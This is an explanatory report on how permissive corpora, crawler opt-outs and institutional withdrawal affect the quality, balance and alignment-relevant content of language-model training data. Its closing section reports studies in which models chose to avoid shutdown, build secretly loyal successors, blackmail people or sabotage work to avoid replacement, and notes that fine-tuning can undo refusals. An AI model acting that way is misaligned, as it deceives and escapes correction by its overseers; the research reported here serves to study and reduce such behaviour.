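*MixtureVitae* (2025) shows that a corpus built mostly from permissive text can nearly match a good web corpus, but it used a looser rule for inclusion. It added sources its builders judged low-risk, along with a lot of maths, code, reasoning and instruction text, much of it written by AI models. On the nine tests where such material helps least, FineWeb-Edu leads by 0.64 to 0.59. Kandpal and colleagues avoided AI-written text because it is unsettled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed works can be openly licensed. The best result from mostly permissive text therefore depends partly on text whose legal status is unclear.

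Pleias trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on Common Corpus, then made three more passes over a filtered part of it. On a multilingual grammar test the model scored 0.797, against 0.799 for Google's similarly sized Gemma 3. On two tests of everyday reasoning it scored 0.526 and 0.541, while Gemma scored 0.59 on both and guessing would give 0.5. Training on the corpus seems to work well for grammar, but this small model learned little everyday reasoning from it.

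A weaker model trained on clean data can reduce the risk that a stronger one will repeat copyrighted text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile, for this purpose. As the stronger model writes, the method limits how far its next-word predictions can depart from TinyComma's. If only the stronger model has memorised a novel, this limit makes it less likely to recite the next line.

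### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

The Swiss Apertus models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, are open in a different sense from Comma. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained them mainly on ordinary web pages, most of which have no open licence, but left out sites that had refused AI crawlers. They published the full recipe for the training data, which covers 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages and is about 40% non-English.

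Apertus is unusual because its developers applied AI opt-outs retroactively. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, took the top million English sites and the top million non-English sites, and fetched every robots.txt file they could still reach in January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted that site's pages from all the archives they used, which ran from 2013 to 2024. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, for example, they also deleted its articles from 2014. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

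This goes further than the IETF's drafts, which do not affect earlier copies, but it has gaps. The developers treated a site as willing if they couldn't find its file, and they did not check sites outside the two million. Copies of a refusing site's articles also stayed in the corpus if they came from other sites.

Several other rules governed the data:

- **Code** came from permissively licensed parts of The Stack and the Common Pile.
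- **Personal details** such as email addresses and bank account numbers gave way to neutral markers, except in the code and maths data.
- **Toxic text** was the 5% of documents that a classifier scored highest in each of nine languages, and the developers deleted it from the general web data.
- **Memorisation** was the target of a training method called the Goldfish objective. It ignores about 2% of the tokens when correcting the model's predictions, so the model never learns a passage in full. According to *Apertus*, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages repeated 128 times.

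The last of these could matter to Wikipedia, whose text developers often repeat in training. It might also reduce the legal risk of releasing a model's weights.

Apertus matched or beat other fully open models of its size on multilingual tests. Its developers released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after training the larger model on a further two trillion tokens and the smaller one on four trillion (CSCS, 2026). Version 1.5 can also process images and audio. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. One developer, quoted in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), says the team is not trying to compete with the leading commercial models.

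Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus has been downloaded four million times but still lags well behind in programming, maths and reasoning, even against open-weight models of similar size. One engineer who works with Apertus estimated that its first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, attributes part of the gap to data that a fully open project cannot use. Opt-outs probably account for a small part of the gap. Commercial developers also have more computing power and can buy or generate data for coding and maths. Experiments on the data compliance gap can isolate the effect of the pages excluded by opt-outs.

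The developers also handle removals after training, which a dataset's publisher can't do. In *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI promises to update the filters when people ask for their personal data to be deleted, and to release new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to replace their copies every six months. Old versions retain whatever they learned from the deleted text.

### Old books and official documents

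Public-domain text is mostly old or official. At least 60% of Harvard's scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and about a third has no usable date. Patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile. Government, legal and financial records make up a fifth of Common Corpus, and many of its books and newspapers are from the 18th and 19th centuries.

A model can learn long, careful prose from such books, but it may also learn outdated facts. Harvard's topic classifier put 34,571 volumes under medicine, and most of those probably predate antibiotics. Old text can also be racist, sexist or otherwise abusive. Pleias built a classifier called Celadon to find such passages, but a classifier of that kind won't flag a polite chapter that recommends a dangerous treatment. Dates in the metadata are more useful for that, because a developer can use them to leave out old medical books, or to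 set those books aside for training a model of how people wrote in 1890.

Builders can also give these sources less weight. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source, compared the results, and repeated the better sources more often. This prevents patents from dominating the mix but doesn't supply the missing blogs and conversations. Old library books are more valuable in languages with little text online. Harvard's collection has at least 10 million tokens in each of 105 languages, and Cargnelutti and colleagues note that a few million tokens can make an important difference to a model in languages with little text.

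### Whether clean corpora subsidise the largest developers

AI companies pay for some of this work. Microsoft and OpenAI gave money to Harvard's initiative. The Mozilla Foundation and Sutter Hill Ventures, a venture capital firm, supported the Common Pile, and the French state and technology companies supported Common Corpus. This support could influence which collections libraries digitise first, though it doesn't make the text worse. A donor that wants long English books may not pay to scan a small archive's handwritten records.

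Critics can reasonably object that the largest developers gain most from a free, clean corpus because they have the most computing power to train on it, and no open licence prevents this. But those companies also need the corpus least. Google, for example, scanned Harvard's books from 2006 onward, and Harvard's initiative had to write special software and wait at least 15 days to get the files back from Google's servers. Publishing the books gave Google little it did not already have, while making them available to researchers who could never have scanned a million volumes.

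Most of the known reuse is also by smaller projects. Apertus took code from The Stack and the Common Pile, and the Dutch GPT-NL project drew on Common Corpus. This evidence is incomplete because the largest companies may use the same files without disclosing it. But those companies can afford to clean public-domain books themselves, and a university group usually can't. Publishing the corpora therefore probably narrows the gap between smaller projects and the largest companies, even if the largest companies gain more in absolute terms.

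Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative has tried to limit what companies get for free. Its *Institutional Books 1.0* allows only noncommercial use, forbids redistributing the files, and asks companies to contact the initiative before training on them. Greg Leppert, the initiative's executive director, described these terms as temporary. The aim was to favour open and noncommercial users, win support from companies, and eventually release everything on ordinary open terms.

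These terms also burden the wrong people. The ban on redistributing files keeps the books out of the Common Pile and similar corpora, and a two-person start-up has to ask permission just as Microsoft does. The terms bind only people who accept them, since the books themselves are in the public domain. A short period of restricted access may be justified if it brings in money to scan more books, but permanent restrictions would make the corpus much less useful to the small developers who need it most.

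A library can also benefit from the work itself. The Boston Public Library plans to add the improved newspaper text to its own search system, so that someone looking for an ancestor's death notice can go straight to it instead of reading whole issues. Readers would benefit even if no AI company gives anything back.

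## How withdrawal changes the quality and diversity of training data

When an institution withdraws its text through an opt-out, a block or a contract, copies usually remain in corpora that developers already hold or can still collect. The effect on training data depends on how much text the institution supplied and how much of it remains in those corpora.

### How much of a source survives

Suppose a source supplies a share s of a corpus, and a fraction r of its text survives in mirrors, quotations and old archives after it withdraws. Out of every 100 tokens, the source used to supply 100s and now supplies 100sr. The corpus as a whole has lost 100s(1 − r) tokens. Dividing what the source still supplies by what remains of the corpus gives its new share:

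s′ = sr / (1 − s(1 − r))

If a source makes up 2% of a 100-token corpus (s = 2%) and 40% of its tokens remain after withdrawal (r = 40%), the source shrinks from 2 tokens to 0.8 and the corpus from 100 to 98.8. The source's new share is about 0.8%, which is roughly s times r because removing so few tokens barely changes the size of the corpus.

A developer can restore the old share by repeating the surviving text 1/r times, or two and a half times here. Repeated text is nearly as useful as fresh text for up to about four passes, but repetition can't recover pages that have no copy.

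Few measurements of r exist, but the data compliance study by Fan and colleagues allows a rough estimate. They searched for passages matching *The New York Times*, the health news site Medical Xpress and Stack Exchange, before and after removing the sites that refuse AI crawlers. If the filter cut the number of documents by the same 8% as the number of tokens, then about 69% of the matches with *The New York Times* remained, compared with 83% for Medical Xpress and 59% for Stack Exchange.

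These estimates are probably too high, because a document counts as a match even if it shares only one passage. Medical Xpress, for example, republishes university press releases that other sites also carry. Most of the surviving matches with Stack Exchange were passages that users had quoted from elsewhere, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" that also appear on Wikiquote. So the survival rate for answers that Stack Exchange users wrote themselves may be much lower than 59%, even though the licence lets anyone republish them.

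Facts in a withdrawn text can also remain in the training data if other texts state them. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on six million Wikipedia articles in a way that lets its developers remove what it learned from any one of them. To judge the removal, the paper separates facts that several articles share from facts specific to one article, then checks which of the specific facts a model retrained without the article still gets right. Hundreds of pages mention that chlorophyll absorbs light, so a model would learn this without the photosynthesis article. The year a village school closed may appear on only one page. Two withdrawals with the same r can therefore reduce what a model learns by very different amounts.

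### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues introduced the term "data compliance gap" for the difference in performance between models trained with and without pages whose publishers have opted out. They started with FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the FineWeb corpus, and removed every site whose robots.txt, as of January 2025, disallowed all crawlers or any of 11 named AI crawlers. These sites accounted for 8% of the tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, using 100 billion tokens for each. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news sites, which accounted for roughly another 4% of the tokens.

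The table shows the average over ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the results for four of them. In WinoGrande, the model decides which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The other three are multiple-choice question sets.

| Test | No filter | Opt-outs removed | Opt-outs and all news removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 | Varies by test |
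| ARC-Easy | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | About 25 |
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20 |
| WinoGrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 50 |

The model that respected the opt-outs did slightly better on average, but only because of WinoGrande, where the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads 41.4 to 41.1. Neither difference means much, and the filter probably made no measurable difference to general knowledge at this size.

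The filtered model did do worse on some narrower tests, such as factual questions in a set called Pinocchio where the fact came from a table or list, or where someone had altered a statement to mislead AI models. Fan and colleagues suggest that the filter removed scientific and medical pages, which contain many tables, and newspapers, which may help a model resist false claims. Filtering also slightly lowered the proportion of news articles and science and technology pages in the corpus and raised the proportion of personal blogs.

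Withdrawal most clearly reduced models' medical knowledge. Fan and colleagues took models trained only on permitted pages and trained them a little further, adding back refused pages on one subject at a time. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding back medical pages raised scores on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 and scores on public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. News, maths and science pages made no consistent difference. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, medical pages did not reliably help, so the benefit seems to depend on the model having already learned a good deal.

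The medical result is the most relevant to commons institutions. The refused medical sites included commercial ones such as WebMD, but also BioMed Central, an open access publisher whose papers are mostly under CC BY. The experiment added all of these sites back at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the openly licensed papers. The refused maths and science sites included Stack Exchange.

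Several features of the design make the gap look smaller than it might be in practice:

- Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, far fewer than the corpus contains, so the filtered model simply read other pages in place of the refused ones. The experiment tests a change of mix and not a shortage of text.
- The unfiltered corpus was already missing pages from sites that had refused Common Crawl at the time of its visit.
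- A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too small to retain what the refused pages teach. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option questions about *New York Times* articles. The unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%, when guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o got 89.8% without seeing the articles.
- The filter used opt-outs from January 2025, and refusals have spread since then.

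### Larger models and rarer facts

The National Library of Norway led the closest experiment with larger models, which the country's culture ministry wanted as evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 7 billion parameters trained on two corpora. The smaller corpus had 40 billion words of web pages, public-domain works, openly licensed reports and similar text. The larger one added books and newspapers that publishers control, along with more foreign text to keep the languages in proportion, for a total of 82 billion words.

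The larger corpus raised performance by an average of 6.73% across 28 Norwegian tasks. The researchers also gave the first model extra training on particular kinds of text. Newspapers alone raised its scores by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, but fiction lowered them by 1.40%. Some of these gains may come from the extra training itself rather than the kind of text. When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, which had already trained mostly on English, the advantage of the larger corpus nearly disappeared.

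After seeing the Norwegian project's results, some rights holders disputed the agreements that covered their newspapers, and the researchers removed about a billion words from the smaller corpus. This was 2.5% of the corpus, close to the 2% in the worked example, and models trained on the rest performed about as well as before. Losing one source of that size made no measurable difference, but having no publishers' text at all did. A study that removes one institution at a time can therefore find no effect each time and miss the effect of many leaving together.

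Majithia and Simperl, of the nonprofit Open Data Institute in London, studied a source closer to a commons institution, British government websites, which are free to read and mostly openly licensed. In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (2024), they applied unlearning, a form of training in reverse that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text, to five small models, using 20 government pages about welfare benefits. They asked each model 18 questions a citizen might ask, before and after unlearning. Factual errors rose by 42.6% on average, while the models' fluency hardly changed.

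The model's answers about mental health support for veterans were unaffected, but its answers about how one benefit interacts with another became much worse. Majithia and Simperl counted how many of the first ten non-government search results could answer each question, and the model's answers worsened less when more of them could. Unlearning only imitates withdrawal and may also damage what a model learned from other websites, and one person graded all the answers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the number of independent sources determines the loss.

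Withdrawal also has little effect unless the institution was publishing in a form that reaches training corpora. Majithia and Simperl tested whether models could recall statistics from data.gov.uk, the UK government's portal for downloadable datasets, and concluded that the portal is not an important source for AI. If the government closed it to developers, language models would lose very little.

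Rare facts may be more exposed to opt-outs than the 8% figure suggests. SimpleQA is a set of short questions, many about obscure subjects, each with web pages that support the answer. When researchers prepared a cleaner version, they dropped every question whose supporting pages came from publishers that use AI opt-outs, which cut the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855, a loss of 30.4% (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). Some of those facts surely appear on other sites too, but a test without these questions can't measure whether models have stopped learning the answers.

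### Which news sites refuse

A corpus can become narrower or more slanted even if its average quality stays the same. Two groups of researchers have compared which news sites refuse AI crawlers, both using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers assess outlets for accuracy and political leaning.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 sites rated as reputable with 710 rated as sources of misinformation. They checked each site's robots.txt for rules against 63 AI crawlers, fetching the file from seven places around the world in case sites treated visitors differently by region. Of the reputable sites with a valid file, 60% disallowed at least one of these crawlers, compared with 9% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one.

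Older copies in the Internet Archive show that half of the reputable sites already refused at least one AI crawler by January 2024, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose only from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025. The gap persisted among sites of similar rank outside the 10,000 most visited, so popularity doesn't explain it.

Of the sites still working, 3,299 were reputable and 672 were misinformation sites, or about five to one. If a developer respected every refusal, including those aimed only at other companies, 1,391 reputable and 627 misinformation sites would remain, or about two to one. These counts cover one list of mostly English sites, and the researchers did not examine any training corpus. Developers can also use the same ratings as the researchers to exclude known misinformation sites.

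The two groups differed less in how often they actually blocked crawlers. When the researchers requested each site's homepage while posing as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked them. Hosting companies' security settings may cause many of these blocks. A developer whose crawler ignores robots.txt but gives its real name would therefore lose about the same proportion of each group. The skew toward misinformation mostly affects developers who respect robots.txt.

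Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million sites that Chrome users visit most. They measured political leaning in two ways, one of which used reviewers' ratings of 3,668 news outlets. Of the outlets rated politically neutral, 58.0% disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones.

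The other measure came from earlier researchers, who matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored each site's audience by how evenly Democrats and Republicans shared its links. Among about 15,200 such sites, 18.5% of those with balanced audiences refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with strongly Democratic audiences and 7.0% of those with strongly Republican ones. In September 2022, before AI companies announced crawlers that site owners could refuse by name, balanced and partisan sites refused Common Crawl at nearly the same low rate.

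Bouchaud and Ramaciotti went further than the misinformation study by examining a real corpus, FineWeb. The share of its tokens from partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, presumably counting only sites on the audience scale. The share from outlets rated highly accurate fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that refusals caused these changes, and partisan sites may simply have published more. Their closing discussion compares the periods before and after 2023 and gives much larger increases, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right. The smaller figures are safer to rely on.

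Partisan text differs in vocabulary as well as opinion. "Woman" appeared unusually often with "Black", "White" and "trans" in sentences from sites popular with Democrats, and with "God" and "abortion" in sentences from sites popular with Republicans. A model trained on more text from both kinds of site may learn stronger associations like these, though neither study trained a model to test this.

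General quality did not fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples from each release of FineWeb with the classifier that selects pages for FineWeb-Edu, and on average 8.3% of the text passed before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now refuse Common Crawl, which means much of the older material remains available only because archives kept it. Yet Fan and colleagues removed all the news they identified without lowering their test scores. Standard tests barely measure the balance of a corpus, so a developer who watched only test scores would probably not notice a change in it.

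### From newspapers to commons institutions

The studies of misinformation and political leaning concern news publishers, but some of their findings should apply to the commons. Reputable newspapers refuse AI crawlers more often because they have something to protect and staff who keep their robots.txt files up to date. The same could happen in scholarly publishing. If careful open access journals refused AI crawlers and journals that print almost anything for a fee did not, corpora that respect these refusals would contain a larger proportion of bad papers, even if the total number of papers hardly changed.

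Opt-outs set by a provider's defaults would remove sites from training data according to who hosts them. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a survey of 3.4 million websites in five European countries, attributes between 15% and 78% of opt-outs to the default settings of web platforms and hosting companies. A small archive could drop out of corpora that respect opt-outs because of its choice of web host.

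But newspapers are easier to replace. Many outlets report the same election, and Fan and colleagues think that republished articles and other sources explain why removing news had so little effect. An encyclopedia article about a minor insect, or a repository's only copy of a thesis, may have no independent equivalent. Newspapers can also withdraw selectively. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and others admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block its competitors'. Wikipedia can't reserve its articles for one buyer, because its licence lets every reader copy them.

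The licence also means that r is close to 100% for old Wikipedia text and, at first, close to zero for new text. Suppose Wikipedia supplied 2% of a corpus and then cut off all access, and that a tenth of the text a developer wanted was newer than the latest available copy. By the formula, Wikipedia's share would fall only from 2% to 1.8%. But the missing tenth would include every recent correction and every article about a recent event, so the small drop in share would understate what the developer had lost.

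### Small languages

Wikipedia is a tiny part of the available text in English but most of it in some other languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes corpora in many languages built from crawls by Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Wikipedia supplied 90% of the documents in Santali, a language of eastern India, 80% in Ligurian, 74% in Waray and 62% in Occitan. The Santali corpus had 2,566 documents and about 1.1 million words, compared with 322 billion words in Spanish.

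The formula is misleading for sources this large. The next table assumes that 40% of the text survives, as in the earlier example, and treats shares of documents as shares of text.

| Source | Share before | Share after | Reduction in the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source in the earlier example | 2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Occitan Wikipedia | 62% | 39% | 37% |
| Santali Wikipedia | 90% | 78% | 54% |

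Wikipedia would still dominate the Santali corpus after withdrawing, because there is so little other text. The serious problem is that more than half of the corpus would be gone. In the compliance experiment, the filtered model was trained with other pages in place of the refused ones, but a developer with 1.1 million words can't make that replacement.

Wikipedia does not dominate the training data for most small languages, though. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in about 70% of them more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or Wikipedia, mostly Bible sites. The HPLT corpora are similar. Religious sites supply 99% of the documents in Dyula, 96% in Fon and 95% in Bemba, all African languages. In such a language, Wikipedia may be a small part of the corpus but one of the few sources of ordinary modern prose. If it withdrew, the corpus would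 shrink only slightly, but most of what remained would be scripture.

The Internet Archive supplied much less of the HPLT text overall than Common Crawl did, but it supplied more than 70% of the text in 49 languages before cleaning and deduplication, and in six languages afterwards. If a site in one of those six languages blocks the Internet Archive to keep its pages from AI companies, it may close the main route by which the language reaches any open corpus. Opt-outs have so far removed less text in other languages than in English, as the filter behind *Apertus* showed, but even a few opt-outs can matter in a small language.

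In *PashtoCorp*, Rahman (2026) tried to measure directly Wikipedia's value as training data for Pashto, which about 60 million people speak. Rahman assembled a corpus of 1.25 billion words from 39 sources, with Wikipedia supplying 0.7% of the documents. Rahman then removed one group of sources at a time, trained an existing multilingual model further on the rest, and tested how well it could find the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. The model scored about 20% with all the sources and 10.3% without Wikipedia, the worst result for any group.

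That is a large drop for such a small source, but the evidence for it is weak. The test sentences come from Wikipedia, so a model that has read Wikipedia has an advantage. The test has only 100 sentences, and Rahman ran each removal once, with fewer training steps than the run on the full corpus. The original model scored 19.0% with no further Pashto training, so a score of 10.3% after training on hundreds of thousands of other Pashto pages looks partly like noise. Rahman also advises treating these scores as relative indicators. The experiment supports collecting encyclopedic text early for a small language, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia accounts for half of a model's ability.

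The value of a small Wikipedia also depends on who wrote it. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition and deleted almost everything in it because he thought it could not survive otherwise. In the same article, volunteers working on four African languages estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

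*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compares how Wikipedia's language editions treat the same subjects. As a check, the researchers flagged articles that editors had created with Wikipedia's translation tool, or that accounts with names ending in "bot" had created or mostly edited. These made up 13.3% of the 889 articles overall and 41.5% of the 106 in Swahili, but at most 7% in most European editions. The method misses text pasted in from an outside translator and includes translations that a careful editor had corrected. Excluding the flagged articles hardly changed the measured differences between editions, so in this sample machine-made articles were not hiding much disagreement.

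A model trained on a Swahili Wikipedia full of poor translations writes bad Swahili, and people then use such models to produce more articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia's editors restricted a number of people who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding swapped sources and paragraphs based on unrelated material. The problem still seems modest in the larger editions. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates that language models have influenced about 1% of the text in certain categories of article.

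Removing part of a small Wikipedia can improve a corpus. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) filtered every non-English edition with the kind of methods developers normally use on web pages. This removed a large percentage of the text, including articles in the wrong language or script, near-identical placeholder articles and pages made by bots. Models trained on the remaining text mostly matched or beat models trained on all of it, and the weakest editions gained most. An institution can do this filtering better than an outside developer because its editors know the language and can see an article's history. An edition that labelled machine-translated pages in its data dumps would help developers more than one that offered every page unlabelled.

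Machine translation could replace some of the text that a small language loses when an institution withdraws. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) translates good English web pages sentence by sentence to train models in languages that include Swahili and Welsh. The method relies on enough of the original structure surviving the translation errors. This is safer than scraping unlabelled translations from Wikipedia, because the developer knows which text is translated and can choose the source pages. But the translated pages cover only what English websites cover, and they would add little about the local people, places and customs that only a Welsh or Santali editor is likely to write about.

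## Effects on alignment-relevant content

Standard tests measure what a model knows but reveal little about how it behaves, for instance whether it deceives a user or helps someone make a weapon. Commons institutions hold writing about AI, arguments and corrections, hazardous science, and tampered pages, all of which might affect behaviour. No published study seems to have tested how an institution's opt-out, block, contract or corpus changes a model's behaviour. The evidence comes from researchers who altered the training text themselves, so applying it to an archive or an encyclopedia takes some inference.

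### Writing about AI

Pretraining data contains a great deal of writing about AI, including Wikipedia's plot summaries of films about murderous computers and arXiv papers on how models might deceive their developers. Finn (2026) complains in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* that thousands of novels and film scripts repeat the same frightening myths. Some researchers worry that a model addressed as an AI will behave like the AIs in these texts, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

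*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports the first controlled test of this idea. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a stage called midtraining. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. For one, a keyword filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, including most documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. Two others were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of AI-written news articles, research papers and film plots in which an AI in a high-stakes situation behaves either badly or well.

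The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The extra documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based ones, so the textbook column shows whether the effect carried over to new situations.

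| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI writing removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing AI writing. The good examples totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, more than all the Wikipedia text Ai2 had for Olmo 3, but a much smaller amount gave most of the benefit. Another model was trained on only 500 million tokens of them, at the very end of pretraining. After post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout.

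Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Training with good examples lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average. The main weaknesses are that two-option questions are not much like real work, the researchers trained each model only once, and they wrote the extra documents to match many of the questions.

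OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the original questions, the three models ranked as expected, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. On chat tests, which included a blackmail scenario, the copy trained on good examples did not consistently do better than the one trained on bad examples, and both behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly.

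OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misconduct of any kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after post-training, their model trained on examples of AI misconduct behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. An archive of papers on how AI might deceive people therefore probably does little lasting harm to the models trained on it.

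If Wikipedia and arXiv withdrew, much of the sober analysis of AI would go, while frightening fiction would stay on thousands of other sites. The filter removed both, so although the filtered model made about a third fewer misaligned choices on the article questions, withdrawal might not have the same effect. In a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers wrote that they did not expect to recommend filtering out writing about AI, because models would then understand AI much less well.

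Researchers disagree about how early such text has to reach a model. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) placed short first-person comments in about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. An AI model wrote the comments, which judged each document's content against a written set of values. Spreading the comments throughout training improved a 3-billion-parameter model's choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but adding them only at the end did not. Adding them at the end did help the model resist users who tried to trick it into harmful answers. The advantage of early comments in the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one.

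The result may differ from Tice and colleagues' because of the kind of text or the kind of test. The difference matters to institutions because a library could assemble a few hundred million tokens for a late training stage but could not supply a tenth of a pretraining corpus. The experiment also shows that a developer can attach its own moral commentary to any text it holds, including Wikipedia's, without involving the people who wrote the text.

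### Argument and correction

On a Wikipedia talk page, an editor might dispute a figure in the photosynthesis article, then concede when another editor cites a textbook. A model trained on many such exchanges might learn to change its answer when someone shows it evidence. This is plausible, but no study seems to have compared the behaviour of models trained with and without talk pages, code reviews or public policy debates. *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) collects Wikipedia's discussions about deleting articles in three languages, but uses them to test whether models can predict the outcome and identify the policy behind a comment, not to change how the models behave.

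The closest evidence that reasoning in a text affects how a model trained on it behaves comes from Anthropic. In tests, some of its Claude models had blackmailed people or sabotaged work to avoid being replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar situations, which lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement.

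This result is encouraging because talk pages and policy debates also consist largely of people giving reasons. But Anthropic's examples were AI-written and heavily edited. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's principles, the rate rose to 19%. Raw talk pages have had no such editing, and many of their arguments end because one side gets tired. Nobody yet knows whether such text would teach a model to reason well or to argue stubbornly.

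Similarly, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fix a mistake in someone else's text but leave the same mistake in their own. The datasets used to turn several of these models into assistants contained almost no phrases that signal a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake prompted many models to fix it, which suggests that they already had the skill. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether more corrections in the training text would help by training two small models on verified corrections. They became better at predicting corrections they had not seen, but no more reliable at recovering from their own errors, and their general accuracy sometimes fell. The test used only 25 held-out questions for one model and 20 for the other, most of which the models could already answer, so it is weak evidence either way.

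Fan and colleagues' filtered model was easier to mislead with altered facts, but their filter did not single out arguments or corrections.

How an institution packages its text probably affects alignment-relevant content more than its licence does. Wikimedia's standard dump of current articles leaves out talk pages, which come in a separate, larger file. A developer who stops crawling Wikipedia and takes the usual dump gets the photosynthesis article but not the editors' arguments about it. Software Heritage has the same gap. It preserves code and the record of changes, but most review comments stay on the platforms where programmers wrote them.

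### Hazardous knowledge in open archives

Open archives hold papers on dangerous viruses, toxic chemicals and software vulnerabilities because scientists need them to develop vaccines and defences. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can undo the refusals with a little further training, called fine-tuning.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model is safer if it never reads dangerous material, using biology as the test case. They measured knowledge with questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a technical list. The strong version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged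 for the last stage of training, which cut the share removed from that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

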